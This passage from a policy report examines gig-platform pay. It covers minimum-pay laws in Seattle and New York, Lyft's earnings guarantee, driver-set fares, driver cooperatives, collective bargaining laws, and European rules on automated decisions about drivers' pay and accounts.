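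*Seattle's App-Based Worker Minimum Payment Ordinance (SMC 8.37), the First Report* (2026), from the Seattle Office of Labor Standards, found better results. It uses complete data from the five largest platforms, whereas Gridwise covers only couriers who use its app, who may be unusually active. Average base pay after vehicle and other expenses was $15.98 per hour online, compared with an outside estimate of as little as $3.17 before the law. Weekly deliveries rose by 3.2 per cent between the first half of 2024 and the first half of 2025.

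These findings conflict less than they seem to. The $15.98 leaves out tips, the part of pay that fell. Both periods in the delivery comparison come after the law took effect, so the comparison cannot show whether the law reduced orders at the start. The city's figures also support the free-entry explanation. The number of courier accounts active each week rose by 12.9 per cent, four times as fast as deliveries, so the average account had about 9 per cent fewer deliveries. Base pay per hour online still rose from $15.29 to $16.29 over that year, which suggests that entry had not wiped out the gain in base pay. Without tips and data from before the law, the city's figures cannot show whether couriers were better off overall.

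### New York's minimum for each hour of delivery

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced an hourly pay minimum for restaurant delivery since December 2023. By October 2026 it was $22.13 for each hour spent delivering, and platforms also had to pay for some of the time couriers were logged in without an order (Lebowitz 2026, *'Really Precarious'*).

According to DCWP's *Delivery App Report* (2026), average hourly earnings including tips rose from $10.48 before New York enforced its pay minimum to $27.32 in 2026. Couriers received more than $2 billion in additional pay. Customers placed 3.3 million orders a week, 700,000 more than in December 2023. Without a comparison city, we cannot tell how many orders New York would have had without the minimum. But the 161 per cent rise in hourly earnings is too large for inflation to explain, and orders did not collapse.

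Tips fell here too. In the week that enforcement began, Uber Eats and DoorDash moved the tipping option to screens shown only after delivery. The average tip dropped from $3.66 a delivery in November 2023 to $1.18 by January 2026. DCWP puts the total loss at $550 million, about a quarter of the extra pay that the minimum produced.

Since 26 January 2026, new laws have required apps to offer a tip before or during checkout, with one option of at least 10 per cent. Over the next four weeks, the average tip rose to $2.29. Such a sharp rise is good evidence that screen design affects tips, whatever customers think about a legal minimum. The platforms still sometimes used lower default tips in New York than elsewhere.

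New York's result was probably better partly because platforms there started to control who could work. They had to pay for part of couriers' waiting time, so every extra courier cost them money, and they replaced open access with scheduled shifts. Seattle's law gives couriers a right of access to the platform and bars penalties for refusing offers, which protects their freedom but also keeps entry open. New York's workforce shrank after the minimum began and grew again in the first half of 2025, according to an industry group's data reported by Streetsblog NYC (2026).

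The platforms also absorbed part of the cost. They kept 60 per cent of the fees they charged customers and restaurants before the minimum and 40.5 per cent, or $5.36 an order, afterwards, according to Streetsblog NYC (2025). The economist James Parrott argued there that the companies had considerable room to reduce their share. He did the research behind the city's ride-hailing minimum, so he is not a neutral observer, but the figures support his argument.

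Scheduled shifts limit couriers' freedom to choose their hours, which studies found many Uber drivers valued highly. A platform that allocates shifts can also withhold them. Lebowitz reports that apps temporarily lock couriers out of scheduling, and that some couriers take risks in traffic because they fear losing access. A city law that starts in January 2027 will require platforms to provide a reason, notice and an appeal when they permanently remove a courier, but platforms will still be able to lock couriers out temporarily without explanation.

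Grocery couriers gained the same protection in January 2026, which extended it to about 26,000 more workers at companies such as Instacart and Shipt (DCWP, *Major Victory for NYC Delivery Workers*, 2026). According to DCWP's *Notice of Rights for NYC Grocery Delivery Workers*, the starting rate is $21.44 an hour before tips for preparing and delivering orders, and apps must explain in writing how they calculate pay. At that rate, the $4 that Instacart pays for its smallest batches covers about 11 minutes of work.

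Enforcement remains difficult. Uber Eats and two smaller apps agreed to repay $4.6 million to couriers they had underpaid or unfairly removed in 2023 and 2024. Platforms can also pass deliveries to outside companies that ignore the minimum, as Lebowitz (2026) describes in *Lawless Delivery App Motoclick 'Subverting' Minimum Pay*.

### Lyft's 70 per cent promise

In February 2024, Lyft voluntarily began guaranteeing drivers at least 70 per cent of rider payments each week, after external fees. If a driver's share falls short, Lyft pays the difference at the end of the week. It also began showing drivers how each fare was divided.

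External fees can make the driver's share of the full fare much smaller. If a rider pays $40 and $12 of that goes to insurance and government charges, the 70 per cent guarantee applies only to the remaining $28. The driver then receives at least $19.60, or 49 per cent of the fare.

Lyft introduced the change in its major markets three months before the rest of the country, which gave researchers a comparison group. *Platform Design, Earnings Transparency and Minimum Wage Policies*, by Li, Liu and Sundararajan of New York University, uses about 47 million rides in Los Angeles and two neighbouring markets that did not yet have the guarantee. The researchers counted drivers as covered from the week they first completed a trip in Los Angeles, because Lyft then applied the new terms to all their trips.

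Researchers estimated the effect of Lyft's pay guarantee in four ways and found that drivers' weekly hours rose by 8.6 to 33.3 per cent. Trips per driver, hourly earnings and Lyft's revenue per hour of driving also rose. The researchers say that drivers, riders and the platform all benefited, and suggest that such guarantees could replace minimum pay laws.

The larger estimates are probably too high. A driver who takes a month off and returns in March joins the covered group in the same week their hours jump from zero, while drivers still away remain in the comparison group. The researchers adjust for past activity, but this cannot fully remove the problem. This bias would make the effect look largest in the first week and then shrink, which is what they found, though they attribute the pattern to the novelty of the guarantee. The lowest estimate, 8.6 per cent, is more believable because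 it compares 1,335 drivers who had worked steadily in Los Angeles and joined at the start with their own behaviour a year earlier.

The earnings results raise similar doubts. For the guarantee alone to raise hourly earnings by 18 per cent, the lowest estimate, it would have to lift a typical driver's share of the fare after fees from 59 to 70 per cent. The highest estimate would require a starting share of about 40 per cent or less. The data also do not show when drivers were waiting, so the hourly figure counts only the time from accepting a trip to dropping off the passenger. The study therefore could not have detected longer waits, which helped wipe out the gains in Seattle.

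Some drivers had received more than 70 per cent in every week before the change, so the guarantee would not have raised their pay. Their hours still rose by 31 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for the others. Li, Liu and Sundararajan conclude that seeing how Lyft divided each fare also affected drivers' hours, perhaps more than the guarantee did. This is plausible, but the study's definition of covered drivers could also produce a rise in both groups.

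Drivers also became choosier, cancelling slightly more accepted trips, and riders waited about 2 per cent longer. The share of trips that began in busy areas rose by 17 per cent and the share at peak hours by 7 per cent. This is some of the only evidence from real drivers of what happens when a platform reveals more about pay.

The argument that guarantees can replace laws has larger problems. Preliminary results suggest that drivers who also worked for other platforms responded more strongly, so some of the extra hours may have come from Uber. If every platform offered the same guarantee, that part of the gain would disappear. The comparison also ended after three months, when the guarantee became national and left no market without it to compare against. Lyft supplied the data but did not pay for the study.

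A guaranteed share of the fare also protects drivers differently than a pay minimum does. If a driver's riders pay $200 after fees in ten hours, the guarantee gives the driver $140, or $14 an hour before expenses. If more drivers join and the same ten hours bring in only $120, the driver gets $8.40 an hour and Lyft has still met its guarantee. New York's formula sets a minimum for each trip regardless of the fare, and that minimum includes typical waiting time.

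Lyft can end its guarantee at any time, or change which charges count as external. Drivers who lose a company guarantee can only complain or leave. Platforms also got around legal minimums within weeks or months, using lockouts and new tipping screens. But New York could demand data, find the problem and rewrite the rule, although this took more than a year from the start of the lockouts.

### Switching off surge in an emergency

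Some limits apply to what customers pay. In July 2014, Uber agreed with New York's attorney general to cap surge pricing during emergencies covered by the state's law against price gouging. The cap is the highest price from the previous 60 days after excluding the three highest, each from a different day. If the top multipliers had been 4.5, 3.9, 3.2 and 2.8, the limit would be 2.8. Uber said it would follow the policy across the United States.

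A cap like this still needs a person to declare an emergency. During the hostage siege in central Sydney in December 2014, Uber's software raised nearby fares to as much as four times the usual level. The company at first defended the increase as a way to attract drivers, but after public criticism it offered free rides out of the area and refunded people who had paid more. After the London Bridge attack in June 2017, Uber said it had suspended surge near the scene as soon as it heard the news, and across central London soon afterwards, but some passengers had already faced higher prices. Software that updates every few minutes will usually react to a rush of requests before staff know what caused it.

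Staff can also misjudge a decision to turn off surge pricing. In January 2017, taxi drivers stopped serving Kennedy Airport in New York to protest against a federal travel ban, and Uber announced that it had turned off surge there. Many customers saw this as an attempt to undercut the strike and deleted the app, though Uber denied that intention.

Turning off surge makes rides cheaper without making them easier to get, as the New York outage on New Year's Eve showed. In the concert example, a platform that sets fares and pay separately could instead charge riders $10 and pay drivers as if the fare were $16. Drivers would then provide 160 rides an hour instead of 100, and covering the $6 difference on each ride would cost the platform $960 an hour.

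## Can workers set the prices themselves?

Legal minimums and company guarantees limit how little a platform's software may pay, but the company still runs the software. Workers could take over some of the company's decisions by naming their own prices, owning the platform, or bargaining with the company as a group. None of these has yet given drivers control of pay on a large ride-hailing service.

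### Drivers who chose their own fares

California's Assembly Bill 5, which took effect on 1 January 2020, aimed to make companies treat many gig workers as employees. A company that sets the price of every job looks like an employer, so Uber began letting some drivers set their own prices. The Los Angeles Times' *Uber tests letting some drivers in California set their own fares* (2020) called this an effort to bolster Uber's argument that drivers are independent.

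The test covered airport trips in Santa Barbara, Palm Springs and Sacramento. Drivers could raise their fares in steps of 10 per cent, up to five times Uber's standard rates, according to E-Commerce Times' *Uber Tests Plan to Let Drivers Set Their Own Fares*. In the first week, drivers who set a price below the surge price received the surge price. After that, drivers could also set fares below the standard rate.

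Uber offered the feature more widely in July 2020. Drivers who did nothing stayed on the default setting, "Auto-pricing", PYMNTS reported. Some drivers in the first test said their total pay had fallen because riders could pick cheaper drivers, according to Digital Watch's *Uber allows Californian drivers to set their own rates*.

Uber withdrew the feature in April 2021. It told drivers that over the previous few months, 80 per cent of riders matched with a driver charging more than the standard fare had declined and not requested another ride. Drivers who set high multipliers also received fewer requests.

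A price that most riders refuse can still suit a driver, because each refusal takes up little time. Suppose a driver waits ten minutes for each match, and a job takes 20 minutes and pays $10 at the standard rate. If nobody refuses that rate, the driver earns $20 an hour. If the driver charges 2.5 times as much and four in five riders refuse, the driver waits 50 minutes for a $25 job and earns about $21 an hour while using much less fuel. But four riders have gone without a ride from that driver and the platform has lost its share of their fares, and the driver bears almost none of these losses.

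Uber's figures cannot show how much harm the multipliers did, because Uber gave no refusal rate for riders offered the standard fare and had made other changes in the same period. Riders saw a price range instead of a fixed price, and drivers saw each trip's destination before accepting. Rider cancellations rose 117 per cent in a year that also included the pandemic. Pickup times rose 56 per cent, which Uber connected with drivers seeing destinations in its notice to them. Uber told the columnist Michael Hiltzik by email that ending driver-set fares was meant to solve the same problem (Hiltzik, 2021, *Uber reneges on the ‘flexibility’ it gave drivers to win their support*).

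Uber's legal position had also changed. In November 2020 California voters passed Proposition 22, which let the companies keep classifying drivers as contractors, so Uber had less need to show that drivers set their own prices. Dubal told Hiltzik that the companies had introduced features they knew drivers would like to win their support, and had then removed them. Uber may have had both motives. Drivers had no say in either decision, because Uber had granted the control and could take it back.

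### What central pricing gains and loses

Filippas and colleagues (2023) studied a car-sharing marketplace that instead took over pricing from car owners, who had previously set their own prices. Owners' revenue rose significantly while renters paid less, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Yet more owners left, and Filippas and colleagues found that sharing control over prices often did better than giving all of it to the company.

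Owners may leave even when their revenue is rising, because their costs can rise by more. Suppose an owner charges $50 a day and rents the car out for ten days a month, which brings in $500. The company cuts the price to $40, the car goes out for 15 days, and the owner receives $600. If each rental day costs the owner $25 in wear, cleaning and inconvenience, the monthly gain has fallen from $250 to $225. Some owners may also have disliked no longer setting the price themselves.

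The company can see every request and idle car nearby, which no single owner can, but the owner knows what a rental costs and when the family needs the car.

Ride-hailing depends more on what the company knows, because conditions change within minutes. When a concert ends, a driver setting a multiplier doesn't know how many other drivers are on their way. If the nearest driver asks for three times the fare, the rider may take a cheaper car from much further away, and long pickups start a wild goose chase. But only the driver knows whether the next trip must end near home.

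One way to share control is for each driver to name a minimum while the software sets the price above it. Uber's rule for the first week worked roughly like this. The danger is that drivers reveal the lowest pay they will accept, and the platform can then offer them exactly that. In the earlier example, Ana will take a trip for $8 and Ben will take one for $12. Ana loses by being honest if the platform pays each driver the stated minimum, but not if it pays both the $12 needed to attract Ben.

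### Drivers who own the app

Drivers who own a platform can agree on one tariff and decide its purpose. They also have to find customers, usually in a city where people already have Uber on their phones.

A labour organiser, a former Uber manager and a driver founded the Drivers Cooperative in New York in 2020. It took a 15 per cent commission. Co-founder Erik Forman said customers paid 5 per cent less than on Uber and drivers earned 30 per cent more, according to the Aspen Institute's *Erik Forman, Co-Founder, The Drivers Cooperative*. For a trip that costs $100 on Uber, the cooperative would charge $95 and its driver would receive about $81. That is 30 per cent more than an Uber driver would receive only if Uber keeps about 38 per cent of the fare, near the top of the range Forman gave for the large companies.

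The cooperative also promised at least $30 an hour to drivers who followed its shift rules. Khafagy (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of NYC’s Driver-Owned Ride-Share*, reports that the cooperative's early software recorded trips but could not track working hours, so drivers phoned in their hours and staff used spreadsheets. A former data engineer said he had warned that the guarantee could not work at scale. The cooperative says it later automated the system, and that between February 2022 and November 2023 it paid drivers about $9 million for trips and $225,000 in top-ups. Three drivers told Khafagy they had not received $30 an hour.

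The cooperative soon shifted from competing with Uber to carrying people with disabilities under a public contract. Revenue reached $5.9 million in 2022, according to The Hustle's *Can drivers take on the Uber-Lyft duopoly?*. By then there was a serious dispute over who was in charge. The drivers owned a share of the business and elected a Driver Board, but that board could only advise on money, and a separate Board of Directors made the final decisions. In May 2023, 16 members of the Driver Board demanded Forman's removal, alleging mismanagement and losses of $50,000 a month. The directors called the claim of losses "completely false". Forman later stepped down as president, but that December two of the cooperative's leaders declared a state of emergency and extended their own terms by three years.

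A sister cooperative in Colorado pays drivers 80 per cent of each fare, has no surge pricing and lets drivers buy a $200 stake. The Hustle puts its membership at 16,000 drivers. Trend Hunter's *Drivers Cooperative–Colorado Launches Its Driver Owned App* (2026), an article written with AI assistance, reports about 1,200 drivers and 2,000 rides a month. Even at the lower count, drivers would average fewer than two rides a month.

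Bharat Taxi in India is far larger. Eight national cooperative institutions, including the dairy federation behind the Amul brand, established it in June 2025. Drivers can become part-owners by buying shares worth 500 rupees, according to an Indian government factsheet, the Press Information Bureau's *Bharat Taxi* (2026). They pay a subscription instead of a commission and keep the whole fare. The cooperation minister, Amit Shah, told parliament that the central government had provided no funding (Indian Cooperative, *8.27 Lakh Drivers Join Bharat Taxi; No Govt Funding*, 2026).

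Shah has said that the drivers, as owners, will decide the cooperative's policies. He also announced that the base rate per kilometre would combine the cost of the vehicle, fuel and a minimum profit for the driver, and that the service would never charge less, according to the Ministry of Cooperation's *Shri Amit Shah interacts with the 'Sarathis' of Bharat Taxi* (2026). Drivers have reserved seats on the board, but these don't guarantee them a majority. After a three-year expansion period, the cooperative plans to return 80 per cent of its profit to drivers in proportion to the kilometres they have driven.

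At its launch in Delhi, Bharat Taxi charged 30 rupees for the first four kilometres, 23 rupees for each kilometre up to twelve and 18 rupees for each one beyond that, Mathrubhumi reported. It advertises no surge pricing, although the government factsheet says fares depend on distance, time and "market conditions", which leaves some room for variation. A fixed tariff does nothing to relieve driver shortages at busy times, but shortages have probably not been the cooperative's main problem so far. In August 2026 it had 848,000 registered drivers and 11,106 rides a day, or one ride for every 76 drivers, according to *Bharat Taxi clocks 11,106 daily rides, onboards 8.48 lakh drivers* (Minakshi, 2026). Drivers had earned 837 million rupees in total, which is less than 1,000 rupees per registered driver, or about the launch fare for one 55-kilometre trip.

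Mostapha Ahidar, a taxi driver, launched NLCabs in Amsterdam with Ivo van Leeuwen in 2026. The app takes 3 per cent of each fare. Nearly 1,300 drivers had signed up by September, but the app had only a few hundred downloads on Google Play (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Amsterdam taxi drivers launch app to rival Uber*). The founders know it will be hard to change customers' habits.

All these services have found drivers more easily than passengers. Signing up is easy for drivers, who can keep Uber open at the same time. A passenger who tries a new app and waits fifteen minutes may not try it again. A low commission doesn't help attract passengers unless the cooperative passes some of the saving on to them, which leaves less for the drivers.

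A cooperative's better terms can also attract so many new drivers that longer waits between trips cancel the gain, as happened after Uber raised fares. Members could vote to stop admitting new drivers, which would protect their own earnings but deny other drivers the better terms. Bharat Taxi has instead registered hundreds of thousands of drivers.

### Why drivers need permission to agree on a price

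Most drivers will keep working for platforms they don't own, but they could set prices together instead of individually. If every Uber driver in Sacramento had agreed to charge 1.5 times the standard fare, riders would have had no cheaper Uber driver to choose. But the agreement might have been illegal, because American antitrust law generally forbids competing businesses to fix prices. The law exempts employees who bargain through a union, but contractors count as separate businesses. Contractor status, which platforms defend as a source of freedom, therefore makes it risky for drivers to act together.

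Drivers on most platforms don't compete on price, because the company's software sets the fare for all of them. Collective bargaining would give them a say in that common fare. Agreements among drivers still raise an antitrust concern, since a group strong enough to raise fares would also leave some riders without a ride. But fares need not rise if the platform pays drivers more by keeping a smaller share.

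In 2015 Seattle passed a measure allowing drivers to bargain collectively as contractors, and it was challenged in court (Axios, *Unionizing Massachusetts rideshare drivers*, 2024). Antitrust law allows arrangements that a state authorises and supervises. In 2018 a federal appeals court held that Seattle's measure did not qualify, because Washington state had not clearly authorised it and did not supervise the bargaining.

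Massachusetts voters approved a law in November 2024 that tries to avoid this fault. The law, as published by the Massachusetts Legislature, is meant to give drivers and companies immunity "to the fullest extent possible" and commits the state to actively supervising them. Drivers can form unions and bargain over wages, benefits and conditions, and companies can also bargain jointly. The state approves or rejects the resulting "negotiated recommendations", according to the Commonwealth of Massachusetts' *Summary of Question 3*. Approved recommendations then become the basis for regulating the whole industry.

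Because the state must approve pay agreements, drivers and companies cannot set pay on their own, but the state is also responsible for considering passengers. State approval may not be enough to protect the law in court. Before the vote, *Question 3*, from the Tufts Center for State Policy Analysis, described industry-wide bargaining as largely untested in the United States and likely to face serious legal challenges.

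### What drivers have won so far

The App Drivers Union in Massachusetts, which represents more than 70,000 drivers, won certification in spring 2026 and began talks with Uber and Lyft in August. By mid-November they had a tentative agreement on grievances and arbitration but disagreed about what should happen before a company closes a driver's account. They had not yet discussed pay (Solis, 2026, *Rideshare drivers plan rally amid Uber, Lyft contract talks*). The union says the apps have shut out drivers who share a name with someone else, and that some drivers failed a photo check after shaving. Lyft says drivers should have meaningful recourse, but that it must be able to act quickly on serious safety concerns. Union leaders complain that the companies lack urgency (Adame, 2026, *Massachusetts rideshare drivers rally for fair contract, higher wages*).

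California followed with its own law in October 2025. It lets more than 800,000 drivers join a union, according to the California governor's office (2025). According to an analysis for the California Senate, the law accommodates Proposition 22, so drivers remain contractors. Drivers were still organising in June 2026, and opaque pay was among their main complaints (Buhl, 2026, *California rideshare drivers join counterparts in unionization push*). Illinois passed a similar law in August 2026.

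The Canadian province of British Columbia took a different route in 2023, when it changed its law to treat platform workers as employees. About 1,000 Uber drivers in the city of Victoria then unionised, and in April 2026 they won a contract, the first of its kind in North America according to *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* (Fong, 2026). Employees can bargain collectively without a special exemption from antitrust law. Fong asks whether the American laws, by letting drivers organise as contractors, legitimise the business model that left them without a minimum wage.

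Companies can ask for large concessions in return for bargaining rights. Hiltzik describes a 2021 bill that the companies were promoting in New York. It would have let gig workers unionise but barred them from striking and stopped local governments from setting their minimum pay. Two large unions withdrew their support. If the bill had passed, New York City might not have been able to set its minimum pay for delivery workers.

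Just Eat's Spanish business signed an agreement with two unions in 2021 that gives workers' representatives information about the algorithms that affect working conditions. The couriers it covers are employees paid by the hour, so the unions did not have to negotiate a formula for pay per job. Negotiating such a formula is harder, and the Massachusetts drivers have not yet started doing so.

### What to ask for

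"Wages, benefits and terms and conditions" is broad enough to cover a pay floor, a limit on the take rate, access to data and notice of changes to the software. A pay floor or a limit on the take rate is easy to write into a contract, but neither sets hourly earnings, because new workers can join freely and erode the gain from higher pay per trip. The union could also ask for a limit on recruitment, though its members would lose some of their freedom to choose their hours.

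A rate per logged-in hour would avoid this problem, but it would give the companies a reason to lock drivers out, as New York's formula did. The contract would then need rules on access to the app too, so bargaining over the rate would extend to most of what the software does.

The formula would be hard to negotiate. Uber retrains its matching model every week, so a contract that described the software in detail would soon be out of date. The two sides could instead agree on results, such as average pay per logged-in hour in each city, with a payment to drivers whenever the average falls short. The software could then keep adjusting prices every few minutes without the two sides having to agree on how.

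Drivers would need the company's records to check such an agreement. Shipt's shoppers could audit their own pay because they knew the old formula, but drivers' own records don't show what other drivers received or how long they waited. Without the companies' data, the union could not tell whether a proposed rate would raise or cut pay.

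## What human oversight does the law require?

European law gives drivers' representatives a right to some of the records that the Massachusetts union would need to bargain over pay. It also requires platforms to have people supervise their software and reserves a few decisions for people. The strictest rules cover account suspensions. Drivers can ask for an explanation of an ordinary pay offer, but no person has to approve the amount.

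### Decisions without a person

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions made by software alone if those decisions have legal effects or affect them to a similar degree. A company can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, allowed by law or based on the person's explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

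A platform can argue that its contracts with drivers would not work without automatic pay offers. If a court agrees, nobody has to check an offer before the driver sees it, but the driver can demand a human review afterwards.

Article 15 also gives anyone subject to such a decision the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

Both rights depend on how much a person took part in the decision. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that, under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, human involvement counts only if the person has the authority and competence to change the decision. Otherwise, a company could pay a clerk to approve whatever the software proposes and then claim that a human had decided.

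### The Amsterdam judgments

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases brought by drivers against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company that also operated in London. Most of the drivers worked in Britain, but Dutch subsidiaries handled the companies' data. In one case, four drivers wanted to know why Uber had closed their accounts for alleged fraud. In the others, drivers asked how the companies assigned rides, calculated prices and estimated the risk of fraud.

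The court first held that the right to an explanation covers only decisions that software makes alone. Metikoš disputes this, noting that the Dutch text can also cover decisions in which software assists a person. Metikoš argues that the English and French versions, which the court relied on, can be read the same way. Austria's data protection authority had taken this wider view in 2020.

On the narrow reading, Uber could defeat a request by showing that its staff had taken part in the decision. Uber said people had reviewed the fraud findings before it closed the accounts, and a lower court accepted this. The Court of Appeal found that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" and treated the closures as solely automated (Fountain Court Chambers, 2023).

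Ride assignment and price calculation also met the test, according to a news report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Nobody reviews a pay offer before it appears on a driver's phone, so the decision is clearly made by software alone. It is less obvious that an offer affects a driver significantly, since one poor offer costs only a few pounds, but the same software sets every offer and so determines most of what a full-time driver earns over a year.

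The companies had to tell drivers, at an aggregate level, which factors the software considered and how much weight each had. The explanation had to be complete enough for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. Uber could meet this standard without publishing its formula, but a truthful answer would still tell drivers whether their own history affected their offers, which they could not find out by comparing phones.

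Uber and Ola argued that such explanations would expose trade secrets. Dutch law lets a company refuse a request for data when refusing is necessary and proportionate to protect someone else's rights. The court held that withholding everything was neither, because the companies could disclose some of the information and keep the rest confidential.

The court also ordered Uber to hand over personal data within a month in a common electronic format, as WageIndicator's *April 2023* explains. Uber had sent PDF files, which the court did not accept as machine-readable. Audits that pool many drivers' records, like the Oxford one, are much easier when a computer can read the files.

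In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice adopted much the same position for the whole Union. It held that a person subject to an automated decision can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

The drivers still had trouble getting explanations from Uber. In October 2023 the Amsterdam District Court found that Uber had failed to comply with one of the April judgments and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The penalties concerned the closure of two drivers' accounts, one from Portugal and one from the United Kingdom, and not pay. At that daily rate, refusing for another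 year would have cost Uber less than €1.5 million. Anton Ekker, the drivers' lawyer, called the refusal "highly objectionable" in a statement published by their union, ADCU.

Regulators can impose much larger sums. In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers it suspected of fraud, and for suspending or permanently removing drivers with low customer ratings. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, which worked on the case, describes a complete absence of human intervention. A French human rights group filed the original complaint in 2020 for more than 170 drivers. The fine covers Uber's practices between 2018 and 2022, and Uber said it would appeal, according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). This case was also about closed accounts rather than pay.

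### The claim over dynamic pay

A case filed in Amsterdam in September 2026 will test whether Article 22 limits how a platform sets pay. Worker Info Exchange International brought it for drivers in the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Germany, Poland and Romania (Richardson, 2026, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*). The group is the international arm of the non-profit that helped the Oxford researchers.

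Worker Info Exchange International alleges that Uber's dynamic pay and ride assignment are automated decisions that significantly affect drivers, and that Uber makes them without the protections Article 22 requires. It also objects to Uber using drivers' data to develop its AI and transferring that data outside the EU. The Dutch regulator had already fined Uber €290 million in 2024 over such transfers. The claimants want compensation and an order to stop the practices. They also want the court to make Uber pay drivers fairly and show how it calculates pay, according to the organisation's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*.

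The claimants hired Oxera, an economics consultancy, to estimate what drivers had lost.

| | United Kingdom, since 2021 | Netherlands, since 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss of income per year | £5,300 | €7,500 |
| Fall in hourly pay after inflation | £3.44 | €7.15 |

If the two rows use comparable prices, the British figures imply about 30 hours of work a week and the Dutch figures about 20, both plausible. The British fall in hourly pay is also close to the £3.14 that the Oxford audit found. That agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent estimates, because the same campaign commissioned one and helped produce the other. The claimants will also have to show how much dynamic pay contributed to the fall, which the Oxford researchers could not do.

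The 2023 judgments help the claimants because the Court of Appeal treated Uber's price calculation as an automated decision. But those judgments only gave drivers information. To win compensation, the claimants will probably have to show that the exceptions in Article 22 do not cover dynamic pay. Uber can answer that its contracts require a price for every trip and that drivers see it before they accept. The claimants can reply that a contract can include a price without basing it on personal data.

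Uber has rejected the campaign's earlier claims about its pay system, including the Oxford figures. Dutch courts first decide whether an organisation may represent the people it claims to speak for, so a ruling on pay is probably years away. Drivers pay nothing to join. Innsworth Capital, a litigation funder, covers the costs. If Uber does not have to pay Innsworth's fee, the funder can take up to 25 per cent of any compensation, or 22.5 per cent from union members.

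### What the Platform Work Directive adds

The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work closes the gap that Metikoš criticised. It applies to software that supports decisions as well as software that makes them, so a platform cannot avoid the rules by having a person approve the result. It also explicitly covers earnings, "including the pricing of individual assignments", so it applies to an ordinary pay offer, but with fewer duties than for a suspension.

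| Platform's duty | Pay offer | Refused payment | Suspended account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose the software's main parameters (Article 9) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Disclose the grounds for such decisions (Article 9) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluate the effects at least every two years (Article 10) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Have a person make the decision (Article 10) | No | Only if as harmful as a suspension | Yes |
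| Explain the decision (Article 11) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Give written reasons by the day it takes effect (Article 11) | Probably not | Yes | Yes |
| Review the decision on request (Article 11) | Probably | Yes | Yes |

Article 7 also limits the data that platforms may use. A platform must not collect personal data while someone is neither offering nor doing work, or process data from private conversations or about a worker's emotional state. This would make it harder to use, for example, where a driver goes on days off to estimate the lowest pay the driver will accept. Article 7 does not stop a platform from using the driver's record of accepted and refused trips, so the directive restricts personalised pay without banning it.

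### Article 9: what workers can find out

Platforms must tell workers the main parameters their software uses, the relative importance of each, and how a worker's own data or behaviour influences its decisions. Workers get a short version of this information by their first working day, and again before any change that affects their working conditions. They can ask for a detailed version, which workers' representatives get without asking before the platform starts to use the system.

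This is roughly what the Amsterdam court ordered, except that drivers no longer have to sue for it. It is also the level of detail that made simulated AI drivers accept far more repositioning offers. A driver might learn that expected trip time matters most and the destination less, but still could not recalculate an offer to check whether £18 should have been £20.

It is unclear how often a platform must update the information. Uber frequently retrains its matching model, for example, which can change the weight of each factor while the list of factors stays the same. Platforms will probably announce new systems but not routine retraining, and a court may have to decide whether that is enough.

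Workers can also have their data, including ratings, sent directly to someone else, such as a rival platform or a union that audits pay.

Article 17 requires platforms to give authorities and workers' representatives, on request, the average weekly hours and average income of their regular workers, and to update these figures at least every six months. A union could divide income by hours to get average hourly pay. But the directive does not specify whether hours include waiting time, which made a large difference in the Oxford audit.

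### Article 10: who supervises the software

Under Article 10, platforms must oversee their systems and evaluate the effects of individual decisions on workers at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. They must have enough staff with the competence, training and authority to override the software, and may not dismiss or discipline those staff for doing so.

The evaluation covers equal treatment as well as working conditions, so it could expose software that systematically offers some people less. In 2020, a Bologna court ruled that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully reduced access to shifts for couriers who missed work, even when they were ill or on strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). An evaluation might find such a rule without a lawsuit.

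The platform must act if the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination at work, or finds that decisions have infringed someone's rights. Low pay alone would not require it to change anything. Paying an employee less than the minimum wage infringes their rights, but low pay for a self-employed driver with no legal minimum does not, even if a software error makes every offer too low.

Only a person may restrict, suspend or terminate an account, or make any other decision that is equally harmful. Refusing to pay for a job is not on this list, so a worker would have to show that the refusal was equally harmful.

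This rule could prohibit automatic lockouts like those in New York. The introduction to the European Union's directive defines restricting an account as any limit on a person's ability to work through it, including limits on access to assignments. Software that stops drivers from logging in during quiet hours seems to fit that definition. Read literally, the definition also covers software that sends a driver fewer jobs, though a court is unlikely to require a person to assign every ride. The introduction guides interpretation of the directive but is not binding by itself.

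### Article 11: explanations and reviews

Workers can get an oral or written explanation of any decision that software makes or supports, including a single pay offer, and can discuss it with a trained contact person. For more serious decisions, such as suspending an account or refusing payment, the platform must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect.

Platforms must also give written reasons for decisions that affect "essential aspects" of the contractual relationship. Pay is surely an essential aspect of a contract for work, so drivers could argue that a platform owes them written reasons when it replaces a published rate with dynamic pay. Legislators seem less likely to have wanted written reasons for every offer, since a busy driver may see dozens in a day.

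Workers can then ask for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. This right seems to cover ordinary pay offers, because the wording refers to every decision that a platform must explain. But an offer disappears within seconds, so a review can only lead to compensation or a change in the software. The platform owes these only if the decision infringed the worker's rights.

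Article 11 also excludes many of the people most likely to need it, because it does not apply to "business users" under a 2019 regulation on online platforms. That regulation covers self-employed people who sell to consumers through an intermediary. It has its own rules on complaints and suspended accounts, but it gives them no right to an explanation of each price.

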